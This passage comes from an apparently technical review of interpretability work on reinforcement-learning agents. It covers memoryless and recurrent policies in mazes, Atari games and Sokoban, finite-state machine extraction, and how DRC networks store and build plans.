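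The third premise matters most for episodes that haven't happened yet. With a recording, someone can explain each action from the board that preceded it, without knowing why the next board looked as it did. To predict the network's next 50 moves, they need the transition rule. Knowing that rule is separate from observing the full state, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction. If the dynamics are known and the state is visible, the problem is one of control. If the dynamics are known but the state is partly hidden, the agent also has to estimate the state. If the dynamics are unknown, it has to learn them.

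None of the premises requires the state to be small. If an agent received its entire history at every step, roughly as a language-model agent receives its transcript, the observation would be a Markov state and the argument would still be valid. But the explanation of one step would have to cover inputs that keep growing and never recur. A compact state makes it possible for a person to give the one-step explanation and check it on more than a few cases.

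Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, turned this kind of argument into a proof. They used a simplified version of Pong in which a ball bounces around a box and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. The state is five numbers: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity, and one for the paddle's position. They trained a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests on these numbers, to imitate a neural network that played the game well. Then they wrote the tree and the laws of motion as one set of formulas and had a solver check whether a ball that starts in the upper half of the box is always back there within 40 steps. If this is always true, the player never loses, because the claim applies again each time the ball returns. The solver found a counterexample, and they fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly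 longer.

They couldn't do this for the Atari version of Pong because they didn't have its transition rule, so the third premise failed. For that game they verified only that small changes to the input wouldn't change the tree's action. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the rule was known but nonlinear, so they used a linear approximation and verified only the first ten steps. All these proofs are about the trees, and a tree that earns the same reward as a network may use a different mechanism, so explaining the network still requires looking inside it.

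### A maze network with no memory

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of a network that fits the premises about as well as a trained network can. It is feedforward, with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. At each step it receives a 64 by 64 pixel image of a maze, drawn on a grid of 25 by 25 squares, and outputs a probability for each of the four moves and for standing still. The episode ends when the agent reaches a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

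Within one maze only the agent's position changes, so there are at most 625 states. Mini and colleagues ran the network once with the agent on each free square and drew the resulting probabilities as arrows. This gives a complete map of the network's behaviour in that maze, whatever route the agent takes. If the agent had memory, the arrow on a square could depend on how the agent got there.

The map doesn't explain why the arrows point where they do. To investigate this, one can look for features of the maze that predict the outcome. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate, always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model using three distances is right 82.4% of the time. One of these is the straight-line distance from the separation point to the cheese, which improves the prediction even after accounting for the number of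 steps. An optimal agent would generally need only the number of steps, so this network seems to react to information it doesn't need for the task, like the robot that reacts to wallpaper.

The other approach is to look at activations. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues found by inspection that 11 of them are active where the cheese is. To test this, they replaced the values in those channels with values from a different maze. The most probable action at the separation point changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in that other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

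The 11% is hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation, that the channels represent only the cheese's location, because values from another maze with the cheese in the same place should then have made no difference. A comparison over every free square fits that explanation even less well. Replacing the channels' values shifted the action probabilities by 1.26% on average with the cheese at a random location and by 0.88% with it at the same location, while replacing those of 11 randomly chosen channels shifted them by 0.54% and 0.60%. So the chosen channels have more influence than others, but much of that influence doesn't come from the cheese's location.

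Mini and colleagues could also often steer the agent towards a chosen part of the maze by setting the matching activation in one channel to a high value. They scored this by the average probability per step of the moves that lead straight to the chosen square. On 13 by 13 mazes, the score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that they hadn't found.

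The network has no memory and the image shows the maze, so the gaps in the explanation can't be due to memory or hidden variables. Full observability reduced the problem to explaining a single forward pass, which is only partly explained. The network represents the cheese in the 11 channels, but how it finds a route and how it weighs the cheese against the corner remain unexplained.

### What correct steps can leave out

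Even a correct explanation of every step may not reveal what an agent is trying to do. For the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, "it moved right because the next-action channel for 'right' was active" is true and well supported whenever the agent moves right. But the next-action channels predict almost nothing beyond that one move. Other channels predict moves more than ten steps ahead, so an explanation has to trace the computation within each step back from the output, past the next-action channels, to reach the plan.

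The strategy may also be visible only across steps. One arrow on the maze map could belong to an agent heading for the cheese or to one heading for the corner, but the whole map makes the difference fairly clear. Describing the strategy in this case requires no further facts about the network, because the strategy summarizes what the single steps already contain. Somebody still has to find that summary, which is the part of an explanation most people want.

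Small errors are a more practical worry. If an explanation predicts 99% of moves correctly and its errors are independent, it predicts every move in a 60-move episode correctly only about 55% of the time. In the maze experiment, a score of 0.695 per step gives the agent only about a 3% chance of walking straight to a square ten steps away, although it may still get there by a detour.

The effect of an error depends on whether someone is explaining a recorded episode or predicting one in advance. In a recorded episode, full observability lets them start each step from the real board, so one wrong prediction doesn't affect the next, and the expected number of errors in 60 moves is 0.6. When they predict an episode in advance, a wrong move leads to a wrong board, and everything after it may be wrong too.

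Some errors matter far more than others. Bastani and colleagues consider a policy that copies an expert for T steps and makes mistakes at some small rate. The usual bound on the lost reward grows with T², because a mistake in a critical state can forfeit all the remaining reward. Their own method gives more weight to states where a wrong action loses more reward, and its bound grows linearly with T if the copy is accurate in those states. They also construct a world where one policy disagrees with the expert about once per episode and gets no reward, while another disagrees most of the time and gets almost all of it. The same should hold for explanations. In Sokoban, an explanation that gets every move right except the push that traps a box in a corner doesn't explain why the level was lost, but its average accuracy over moves would still be high.

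A complete state can also be hard to act on. A computer can work through all 38 million arrangements of a small Sokoban level, but the network can't do that in one step. It runs its three layers three times per move, which gives it nine layers of computation in a row before it has to act. Taufeeque and colleagues cite a 4.7% improvement in the solve rate when this kind of network receives the first board ten times before its first move. The repeats add no information, so the benefit must come from the extra computation. The explanation of one step may therefore have to describe a search, which seeing the whole board doesn't shorten.

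### Knowledge in the weights and facts about the episode

An agent that observes the full state may still need to know a lot that the observation doesn't show. In Sokoban, the board shows where the boxes are, but it doesn't show that boxes can be pushed and not pulled. That rule is the same at every step of every episode, so a network can store it in its weights. Box positions change from step to step, so the network has to get them from the observation or its recurrent state.

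Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that some agents must have knowledge of the first kind. They consider an agent that receives a goal along with its observations, where a goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. The agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, for every such goal. From its choices alone, one can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

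√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = ½, δ = 0 and n = 101, this is about 0.07.

The estimate comes from offering the agent well-chosen alternatives. Suppose you want the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the true value is 0.3. You give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways, each of which begins with a different action and then requires trying a in s ten times. The first option succeeds if at most k of the tries lead to s′, and the second succeeds if more than k do. The agent's first action shows which option it has picked. The probability that at most 2 tries lead to s′ is 38%, and the probability that at most 3 do is 65%, so a perfect agent switches from the second option to the first at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 3 out of 10.

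Richens and colleagues tested a version of this on randomly generated worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The researchers also prove that none of the transition probabilities can be recovered from the choices of an agent that is only good at goals for the next step, even if it acts optimally.

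The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but not where it is in the network or whether the agent plans with it. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out Sokoban, since a box in a corner stays there. However, Taufeeque and colleagues found some direct evidence in the Sokoban network: the weights between its path channels encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a transition model.

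Even in a fully observed world, an agent with sequential goals may need memory. If its goal is to visit A and then B, the world may look the same before and after the visit to A, so the agent has to remember that it has been there. Progress towards the goal is then part of the full state, like the time left in an episode with a time limit.

The original proof assumes that the agent observes the state and chooses its actions deterministically. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables otherwise. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions, provided that δ is below ½. (An agent that chose between the two options by tossing a coin would already reach half of the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing.)

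The extension holds even if every state gives the same observation, because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. After its first action, the agent can move at random and will eventually try action a in state s as often as the goal requires. Only the first action depends on knowing the transition probabilities. Cifuentes notes that the agent can achieve such a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, the agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world, and a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. An agent can therefore have a good model of the world's dynamics in its weights without knowing which state it is in.

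## Whether trained networks remember when they need not

The memoryless-policy theorem doesn't establish whether a trained recurrent network relies on information it carries forward from earlier steps. One way to find out is to convert the network into a machine small enough for a person to read.

### From a recurrent network to a finite machine

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, developed a method for doing this. It produces a Moore machine, a finite-state machine whose states each carry the label of one action. At each step the machine receives a symbol, looks up its next state in a table, and outputs that state's action. The method has five steps:

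1. Run a trained recurrent network and collect its recurrent states, along with the features it computes from each observation.
2. Train two autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a code and then reconstruct the input from the code. One compresses the recurrent states and the other the observation features. Each unit of a code can only be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert both autoencoders into the network, so that everything it receives from the observation or from the previous step has to pass through a code. If the score drops, train the combined network to match the original's action probabilities.
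4. Run the result and record its transitions. Each distinct recurrent code becomes a state, each distinct observation code becomes a symbol, and the transitions fill in a table with a row for every state and a column for every symbol.
5. Minimise the machine by merging states as long as its actions stay the same, and then merging symbols that always have the same effect.

A code of 64 units could take about 3 × 10³⁰ values, but a network playing Pong used only about 380 of them.

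Because the codes are inside the network, the machine is closer to the network's own mechanism than a decision tree trained to imitate the network from outside. The extra training in step 3 changes the network, which weakens this advantage somewhat.

### Three tasks with known answers

Koul and colleagues first tried the method on tasks where they knew what the machine should look like. In these tasks, the world is always in one of four modes, and the agent has to pick the matching action at every step. Each observation is a number between 0 and 1. On some steps the number reveals the current mode by falling in that mode's quarter of the range, and on others it is random noise.

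| Task | When the observation reveals the mode | States | Symbols | What determines the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | at every step | 4 | 4 | the current observation |
| Blind | never, but the modes follow a fixed schedule | 10 | 1 | a count of the steps |
| Tracker | only on the first step of each mode | 10 | 4 | the observation and memory |

They ran each task with four combinations of code sizes and recovered the correct minimal machine in 11 of the 12 cases. In the exception, Tracker with the smallest codes, the errors of the two autoencoders added up. That machine had 50 states and was right 98% of the time.

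The number of states doesn't measure memory on its own. In the Amnesia machine, each symbol leads to the same state from every state, so the machine remembers nothing. It still has four states because a Moore machine needs at least one for each action it uses. A Mealy machine, which chooses its action from the state and the current input together, would need only one state here. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses Mealy-like machines because they need fewer memory states.

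### Six Atari games

Koul and colleagues then applied the method to recurrent networks trained on six Atari games and were surprised to find the same three kinds of memory use.

In Pong, one machine shrank from 373 states and 372 symbols to 3 states and 10 symbols and still scored a perfect 21. Each symbol led to the same next state regardless of the current state, as in Amnesia, so the policy seemed to need no memory.

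The Freeway and Bowling networks ignored the screen, as in Blind. The Freeway machine had one state and always moved up. The Bowling machines had between 24 and 33 states but only one symbol. They played an opening sequence of actions, then repeated a loop, which is hard to notice just by watching the game.

The machines for Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing used both memory and observations. The Breakout machines scored only about 400 points, compared with 773 for the original network, because they had lost the rare action of pressing the fire button, which the player has to do to continue after clearing the first board.

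### Small machines that are hard to read

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and two colleagues (2021) returned to these machines and found that the minimal ones were hard to interpret. They explain that minimisation preserves the machine's actions without regard to what its states mean. In Ms. Pac-Man, one state of the minimal machine handled situations that a person would want to keep apart: frames from the start of the game, frames with no ghost nearby, frames with a ghost about to catch the player, and frames from near the end.

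They therefore started from the unminimised machine and only simplified how it was drawn. For example, they replaced a long chain of states that never branches with a single arrow. This left the decision points, the states where the next state depends on the observation.

After this simplification, one Pong machine had a single decision point, which it reached once per round before entering one of three loops. The frames that led to different loops were almost identical. The ball starts in a slightly different place in even and odd rounds, and the network had learned a separate routine for each. A map of the most influential pixels highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which might wrongly suggest that the network was working out how to hit the ball.

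Danesh and colleagues used functional pruning to find out whether such choices mattered. At each decision point, they removed the least-used branch, redirected the machine to the most-used branch, and measured the score. If the score fell by more than a set tolerance, they restored the branch. The table gives the results for the smaller of the two code sizes they tried.

| Task | Decision points before pruning | After pruning | Score before | Score after |
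|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 4 | 0 | 404 | 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 43 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,060 |
| Pong | 0 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Seaquest | 46 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 102 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| CartPole | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 9 | 2 | −77.1 | −80.7 |
| Lunar Lander | 195 | 184 | 180.4 | 172.2 |

In all seven Atari games, pruning left an open-loop policy. It did the same for networks trained with a second, stronger algorithm. The three control tasks at the bottom of the table are stochastic, and their machines kept decision points that made sense. The CartPole machine, which balances a pole on a cart, pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold and then pushes right.

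The Atari result is less surprising than it looks, because in a deterministic game the list of actions from any successful run is already an open-loop policy with the same score. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that a network didn't have to learn a policy so close to open-loop. Pruning could also have failed, since always taking the same branch at a decision point can lead to situations the network has never encountered.

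Pruning shows that the network didn't need its observations to get that score, but the unpruned Space Invaders machine still reacted to them in 102 places. An explanation of the original Pong network has to include the difference between even and odd rounds, even though that difference doesn't affect the score.

### When the screen and the clock carry the same information

The two studies' results on Pong seem to conflict, since one found a policy that reacts only to the current frame and the other found a policy that doesn't need frames. The first result is also odd because a single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

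Determinism can explain both results. These games always start in the same state, and the same actions always have the same outcomes, so a network that always takes its most probable action plays an identical game every time. If no frame repeats within that game, frames and step numbers match one to one. Each frame then also determines the ball's velocity, because it appears at only one point in the game.

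Suppose a game lasts four steps and shows four different frames, and the network plays up, up, down, up. At least two machines fit this:

- A memoryless machine has two states, "up" and "down". Frame 3 leads to "down" and the other frames lead to "up".
- An open-loop machine has four states in a row, one for each step, and ignores the frames.

They would act differently if frame 3 appeared at step 2, but it never does, so the recorded data can't show which one describes the network better.

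Combinations of state and symbol that never occur leave empty cells in the transition table. The Pong table, with 373 states and 372 symbols, has 138,756 cells, and a game that always goes the same way fills very few of them. Both studies used Paull and Unger's 1959 minimisation algorithm for incomplete tables, which can fill the empty cells in whatever way leaves the fewest states. A memoryless machine needs only one state per action, while an open-loop machine may need hundreds. Minimisation therefore favours a memoryless description whenever the data allow one, which probably explains the three-state Pong machine.

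The description extracted from a Bowling network depends heavily on the observation codes. In the 2018 study, the autoencoder gave every frame the same code, so the table had a single column and only an open-loop description was possible. In the 2021 study, a Bowling network with the same score of 60 had 525 observation codes, and its minimal machine had 5 states and 19 symbols. Pruning removed every use of the observation without any loss, although the machine had looked like a policy that responds to the screen.

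The first Bowling network scored just as well when a constant code replaced the frame, which is fairly strong evidence that it ignored the screen. The corresponding test for a memoryless policy is to erase the recurrent state mid-game and check whether the network plays on as before.

### Habits in a fully observed world

In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) give a general account of how one quantity can substitute for another. They call a summary of the state "π-Markov" if it satisfies the Markov condition in the states that policy π visits and for the actions it takes there. This is weaker than being Markov, which requires the condition to hold in every state.

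In one of their examples, an agent crosses a grid from a fixed start to a goal and observes both its location and the time. If it acts at random, only its location predicts the reward. Once it settles on a fixed route, the time determines the location, so the time alone is π-Markov and the agent could choose every action from it.

Agents can also learn to do without memory in a task that seems to require it. Suau and colleagues trained agents in a maze where a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals to visit. An agent that goes up after green and down after purple can then forget the signal, because its location shows which one it received. They tested this by adding ice that made agents slide from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from runs of its current policy, could then no longer choose the right goal.

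Full observability doesn't prevent these habits. In a task called Diversion, the agent observes its column and row, which make up the whole state. The best route stays in the top row, so the row number never changes and PPO agents learned to ignore it. When a barrier forced them into the bottom row, they did badly. Their test scores rose early in training, then fell once they committed to a single route. Agents trained with DQN, an algorithm that also learns from stored runs of older policies, kept doing well if they stored enough of these runs. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up, cites five other studies that report evidence of the same problem.

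"It is in column 3, so it moves right" may therefore be a correct explanation of every move on the agent's usual route. The explanation passes the closure test but omits the row number, because the network doesn't use it. Someone who assumed that the network uses the whole state because it can see all of it would predict the wrong action after a detour.

### Random actions and random levels

Researchers can test whether an agent relies on the screen or on elapsed time by making episodes less predictable. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) compares DQN with the Brute, an algorithm that records the action sequences it has tried and mostly repeats the best one. Both are tested on ordinary deterministic games and on games with "sticky actions", where the game has a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

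| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's advantage came entirely from determinism. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement-learning research, turned sticky actions on by default for this reason.

Randomising only the start is less effective. A common method is to have the agent do nothing for a random number of steps. The game is still deterministic after that, so an algorithm like the Brute can learn a separate sequence of actions for each of a few starting states.

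This stops working when there are too many starting states to memorise. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Procgen games, in which a program generates a new level for each episode. The transitions within a level are deterministic, so the variety comes from the levels. Agents trained instead on one fixed sequence of levels became competent at the first several but learned almost nothing that carried over to random sequences. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

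In a game with new levels, step 12 may require a different action every time, so a network that does well on levels it has never seen can't be replaying a memorised sequence. It must be using its observations, but it might use only the first one. If the rules are deterministic, the first board and the actions since then determine the current board, so a network could work out a full plan at the start and follow it without using later observations. To distinguish a cached plan from a fresh calculation at every step, researchers have to intervene on the recurrent state.

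Randomness also makes machines harder to extract. When Danesh and colleagues tried stochastic Atari games, different episodes passed through mostly different states, and they did not get a machine they could easily analyse. They suggest that either their method was inadequate or the networks had stored many separate routines and used whichever was closest to the current situation.

Later methods allow the machine to be probabilistic, but they have other aims. Hudák and colleagues treat the network as a black box and extract machines from recurrent policies for partially observed problems to calculate the machine's exact expected reward, which isn't feasible for the network. Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, extract a probabilistic Mealy machine from robot demonstrations or runs of a trained policy and use it as the upper level of a new controller. In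 one task, the machine had learned to go back a stage and try again after a failed insertion. But its states come from a separate recurrent network trained to summarise the history, so they describe phases of the task and may not match anything in the original policy.

### Memory in fully observed tasks

The clearest evidence that networks use memory they don't need comes from Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*. They built ten games with random starts, each in a fully observed and a partially observed version. In a few of the "fully observed" versions, such as Minesweeper, the observation is Markov but doesn't show everything. They trained networks that each had one of seven kinds of memory, and gave each network a connection that bypasses the memory, so the network could easily have ignored its memory.

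To find out how much the past mattered, they measured how strongly small changes to each observation would affect the network's value estimates at the end of a run. The share belonging to step t is

δ(t) = ‖∂Q/∂oₜ‖ / Σᵢ ‖∂Q/∂oᵢ‖,

where Q is the estimated value of an action, and the full version also sums over actions. For a memoryless network, the last observation would have the whole share. In the fully observed games, observations from the first two-thirds of the run had a significant share for every kind of memory and every game. The researchers found the same pattern with PPO and DQN.

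This measures sensitivity to tiny changes, which might never affect an action. Wang and colleagues therefore also altered past observations directly. In CartPole, adding noise to one early frame could change the chosen action 50 or 100 steps later. Noise produces frames unlike any in training, so they also shuffled the first few observations of a run, which changes only their order. Shuffling also affected later values and actions, even though the current observation was the same.

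These networks violate the second premise of the argument for explaining whole episodes, that anything the network stores is a fixed function of the current observation. Full observability makes a memoryless mechanism possible, but training doesn't necessarily find one. The shuffled histories were unnatural, though, so the networks may depend less on the past during ordinary play.

On the fully observed games, all seven kinds of network with memory scored lower on average than a network without it. Wang and colleagues suspect that reliance on irrelevant history is one cause, but say they haven't proved it.

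*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026), which studies teams of agents, counts a task as requiring memory only if recurrent agents outperform memoryless ones and their memory also influences their decisions. It measures memory use by conditional mutual information, roughly how much the recurrent state helps predict the action once the current observation is known. In Wang and colleagues' fully observed games, memory influenced decisions without improving the score. Such a measure also requires varied episodes. If every episode is identical and no frame repeats within it, the action can be predicted from the frame alone, so the measure would be zero even for a network that acts entirely from memory.

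## What Sokoban agents carry from move to move

Writing down a phone number stores a fact that thinking can't recover if the note is lost, whereas writing down that 37 × 48 = 1,776 saves the work of calculating it again.

A recurrent state can contain both facts about the world and saved computation. A stored quantity is a fact about the world if it describes something the current observation doesn't show, such as a key behind a door that has since closed. It is saved computation if a network with enough layers could work out something equally useful from the current observation alone.

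To explain a stored fact, you have to find the earlier observation it came from. Saved computation also comes from earlier steps, but you can check it against the current board, for example by testing whether a stored route from a box to a target avoids the walls.

The Sokoban board shows everything except the time left, so a network playing the game needs to remember almost nothing about its state. The best recurrent networks still carry thousands of numbers from move to move. Most of the information researchers have identified in those numbers is the result of earlier computation.

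### The DRC network

Nearly all the evidence comes from one family of networks, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced. A DRC(D, N) has D recurrent layers and runs through them N times before each move. Each run is called a tick. The most studied version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and three ticks per move.

An encoder first turns the picture of the board into 32 channels, each with one number per square. The recurrent layers are convolutional LSTMs (ConvLSTMs). An LSTM is a recurrent unit with gates, numbers that control how much it keeps, adds and passes on. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at every square. In the recurrent layers, each kernel covers a square and its eight neighbours.

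For each channel and square, a layer holds a cell c and an output h, and it updates both at every tick:

c = f · c′ + i · j

h = o · tanh(c)

Here c′ is the cell's previous value, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The gate f sets how much of the old cell to keep, i and j together supply new content, and o scales the output. The layer computes all four from the encoded board, the output of the layer below, and its own previous output. (The bottom layer has nothing below it, so it receives the top layer's previous output instead.)

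After the third tick, the final layers turn the top layer's output into a probability for each move. All the cells and outputs then carry over to the next move. A 10 by 10 board requires 3 × 32 × 100 = 9,600 outputs and as many cells. By comparison, only the boxes and the agent move during a level, and about 25 bits are enough to record their positions.

This network benefits from saving its work between moves because its kernels are small. Information moves about one square per layer, apart from a shortcut that broadcasts each channel's average and maximum to the whole board. On a 20 by 20 level, stored routes had grown only 7 to 10 squares out from the box and the target after four moves. A long route therefore takes several moves to work out, and a network that discarded its progress after every move would have to start again.

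The results below come from separately trained networks. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their main network, which has 1.29 million parameters, for 2 billion steps. Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million steps, on boards that represent the contents of each square as symbols instead of colours.

### Playing without memory

Guez and colleagues used an agent without memory to sort Sokoban levels by difficulty. They trained a DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick, and reset its recurrent state at every step. It still solved about 95% of ordinary levels. They generated new levels and kept those that this agent failed ten times as the "medium" set. The "hard" set contains the medium levels that a DRC(3,3) failed ten times.

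The 95% result shows that an agent can learn to play most levels without memory. This agent never had memory, so we can't infer from its result what happens to an agent that learns to rely on memory and then loses it.

Taufeeque and colleagues later tested their own networks, trained only on ordinary levels, on all three sets. In a thinking step, the network receives the same board again and its chosen move has no effect.

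| Network | Ordinary | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 99.3% | 76.6% | 42.8% |
| DRC(3,3) with six thinking steps first | 99.7% | 81.3% | 49.7% |
| ResNet (no memory) | 97.9% | 59.4% | 26.2% |
| DRC(1,1) | 89.4% | 28.1% | 7.8% |
| DRC(1,1) with six thinking steps first | 92.6% | 33.9% | 9.8% |

The ResNet keeps nothing between moves, yet it beats the DRC(1,1) on every set. More computation within a move can evidently make up for having no memory. The DRC(3,3) leads the ResNet by only 1.4 points on ordinary levels but by about 17 on medium and hard ones. Memory may not account for all of that lead, since the two designs differ in other ways.

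(It may look as if memory harmed the DRC(1,1), which scored 89.4% here and about 95% when Guez and colleagues reset it. But the two figures come from different training set-ups, and Taufeeque and colleagues had trouble reproducing the original results for this small network.)

The recurrent design also learned much faster. After 20 million training steps, the DRC(3,3) of Guez and colleagues solved 80% of ordinary levels, while their ResNet solved 14% and their plain convolutional network solved 25%. By a billion steps, the gap had narrowed, and the three networks solved 99%, 96% and 92% respectively.

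### Thinking time and pacing

Guez and colleagues gave five trained DRC networks up to ten thinking steps at the start of each level. This raised the solve rate on 5,000 medium levels by about 5%, so the networks must carry useful computation from one step to the next. A simpler recurrent network without the grid-shaped layers showed no such gain, which means that memory alone is not enough to benefit from extra time.

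Thinking steps mostly prevent hasty pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at the levels that their network solved with six thinking steps but failed without them. In the failed attempts, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early, which often made the rest of the level impossible.

Bush and colleagues designed levels to provoke this mistake. A box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. The obvious first push fills the near target and seals the corridor. The network needed no thinking steps to solve at least half of these levels when the corridor was 2 squares long, but three when it was 14. This is what you would expect if a stored path grows back from the far end a few squares at a time, and the network only avoids the bad push once the path has reached the entrance.

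In an ordinary game, the agent isn't given thinking steps, but it sometimes gets them by walking in a small circle, without touching a box, back to where it started. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and found 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of them in the first five moves.

Pacing is expensive. A two-move cycle costs 0.2 points in step penalties, and because the training counts rewards 3% less for each step of delay, it also takes about 6% off the value of everything still to come. It could simply be a flaw that training never removed. But several results suggest that most of it buys time:

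- On hard levels, a probe that reads the stored plan scored 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at matching times in other episodes. The plan then improved faster during cycles than outside them, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60.
- Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles.
- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent went on to follow the same path for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels.
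- They also trained networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The cheaper it was to stand still, the more often the agents did that instead of walking in circles, while the total time spent on both stayed roughly constant.

Saying that the agent "is pacing to give itself time to think" still doesn't fully explain any particular step. It describes why training favoured the behaviour. The network doesn't seem to represent that it is pacing, since a probe for whether the agent was in a cycle scored only 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. Explaining a single step requires referring to the state of the plan at that moment, and nobody has worked out in detail how an unfinished plan leads to a step in a circle.

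After pacing through a cycle, the agent faces exactly the same board as at the start but acts differently. A memoryless network that always took its most probable move would repeat the cycle forever. The current board and the weights are therefore not enough to explain the agent's action at these steps, even though the board shows every box and wall.

### Plans that probes can read

Bush and colleagues used probes to predict the next push from each square. The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the raw board. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the network's second layer. F1 is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.

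| Next push from the square | Network, one square | Raw board, one square | Network, 3 by 3 squares | Raw board, 3 by 3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 99.4 | 96.3 | 99.6 | 96.6 |
| Up | 91.3 | 0 | 93.1 | 39.8 |
| Down | 92.6 | 0 | 93.5 | 42.5 |
| Left | 92.5 | 0 | 93.5 | 40.7 |
| Right | 91.6 | 30.8 | 93.8 | 41.9 |

The zeros are less impressive than they look, because a probe on one square of the raw board gets only that square's contents, which are almost no help in predicting where a box will go next. The comparison with 3 by 3 squares is fairer, and probes on the network's activations still score more than 50 points higher. The high scores for "never" mean little, because the agent never pushes a box off most squares.

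Across the whole board, the probe's answers usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. To test whether the agent follows these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where the agent can reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 where it can push a box along a short or a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its weights for the correct direction to the activations at the start of the long one.

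Depending on the layer, this made the agent walk the long path in 90% to 99% of levels and push the box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random changes of the same size also produced the long path in about 30% of levels, so the real effect is somewhat smaller than these percentages, but it is still large and covers a whole solution rather than a single move.

A network without memory can represent much the same plan as the DRC. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a similar probe on their ResNet and got an F1 of 84.5, close to the 86.4 they got for the DRC, although they used medium levels for one and hard levels for the other. The ResNet's plan is as good on the first move as later on, because the network builds it from scratch at every move, mostly in its early and middle layers. The DRC stores its plan, which starts out poor and improves over several steps. This difference is probably the clearest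 sign that the DRC's memory saves computation.

Stored plans can also go out of date. Bush and colleagues changed the walls partway through some levels, which never happens in normal play. When a new wall blocked the planned route, the network found another. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the network switched to it in three of their five published examples and kept to the old route in the other two. A memoryless network's moves could not depend on a wall that was no longer there. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching for better ones.

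### How the network builds a route

Probes show that the network contains a plan, but not how the network makes it. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them into groups.

| Group | Channels | What the channels mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box path | 20 | squares a box will leave in a given direction |
| Agent path | 10 | squares the agent will leave in a given direction |
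| Combined path | 29 | a mixture of several directions |
| Next action, on the agent's square | 4 | the next move |
| Next action, on every square | 4 | the next move |
| Objects | 8 | mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | unknown |

They call the first 59 of these "path channels." They examined the kernels that connect the channels and found that a few operations account for most of the planning.

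The encoder has no nonlinear steps, so the researchers could multiply its weights into a single 9 by 9 kernel for each gate and look at it directly. In a channel for "right", for example, these kernels start a path by placing marks that run to the right from a box and back to the left from a target.

The network extends a path in a straight line using kernels that copy each mark to the next square along. Separate kernels turn the path by copying a mark from one direction's channel into another's. The turning kernels have smaller weights, so the network tends to continue straight until something blocks the way.

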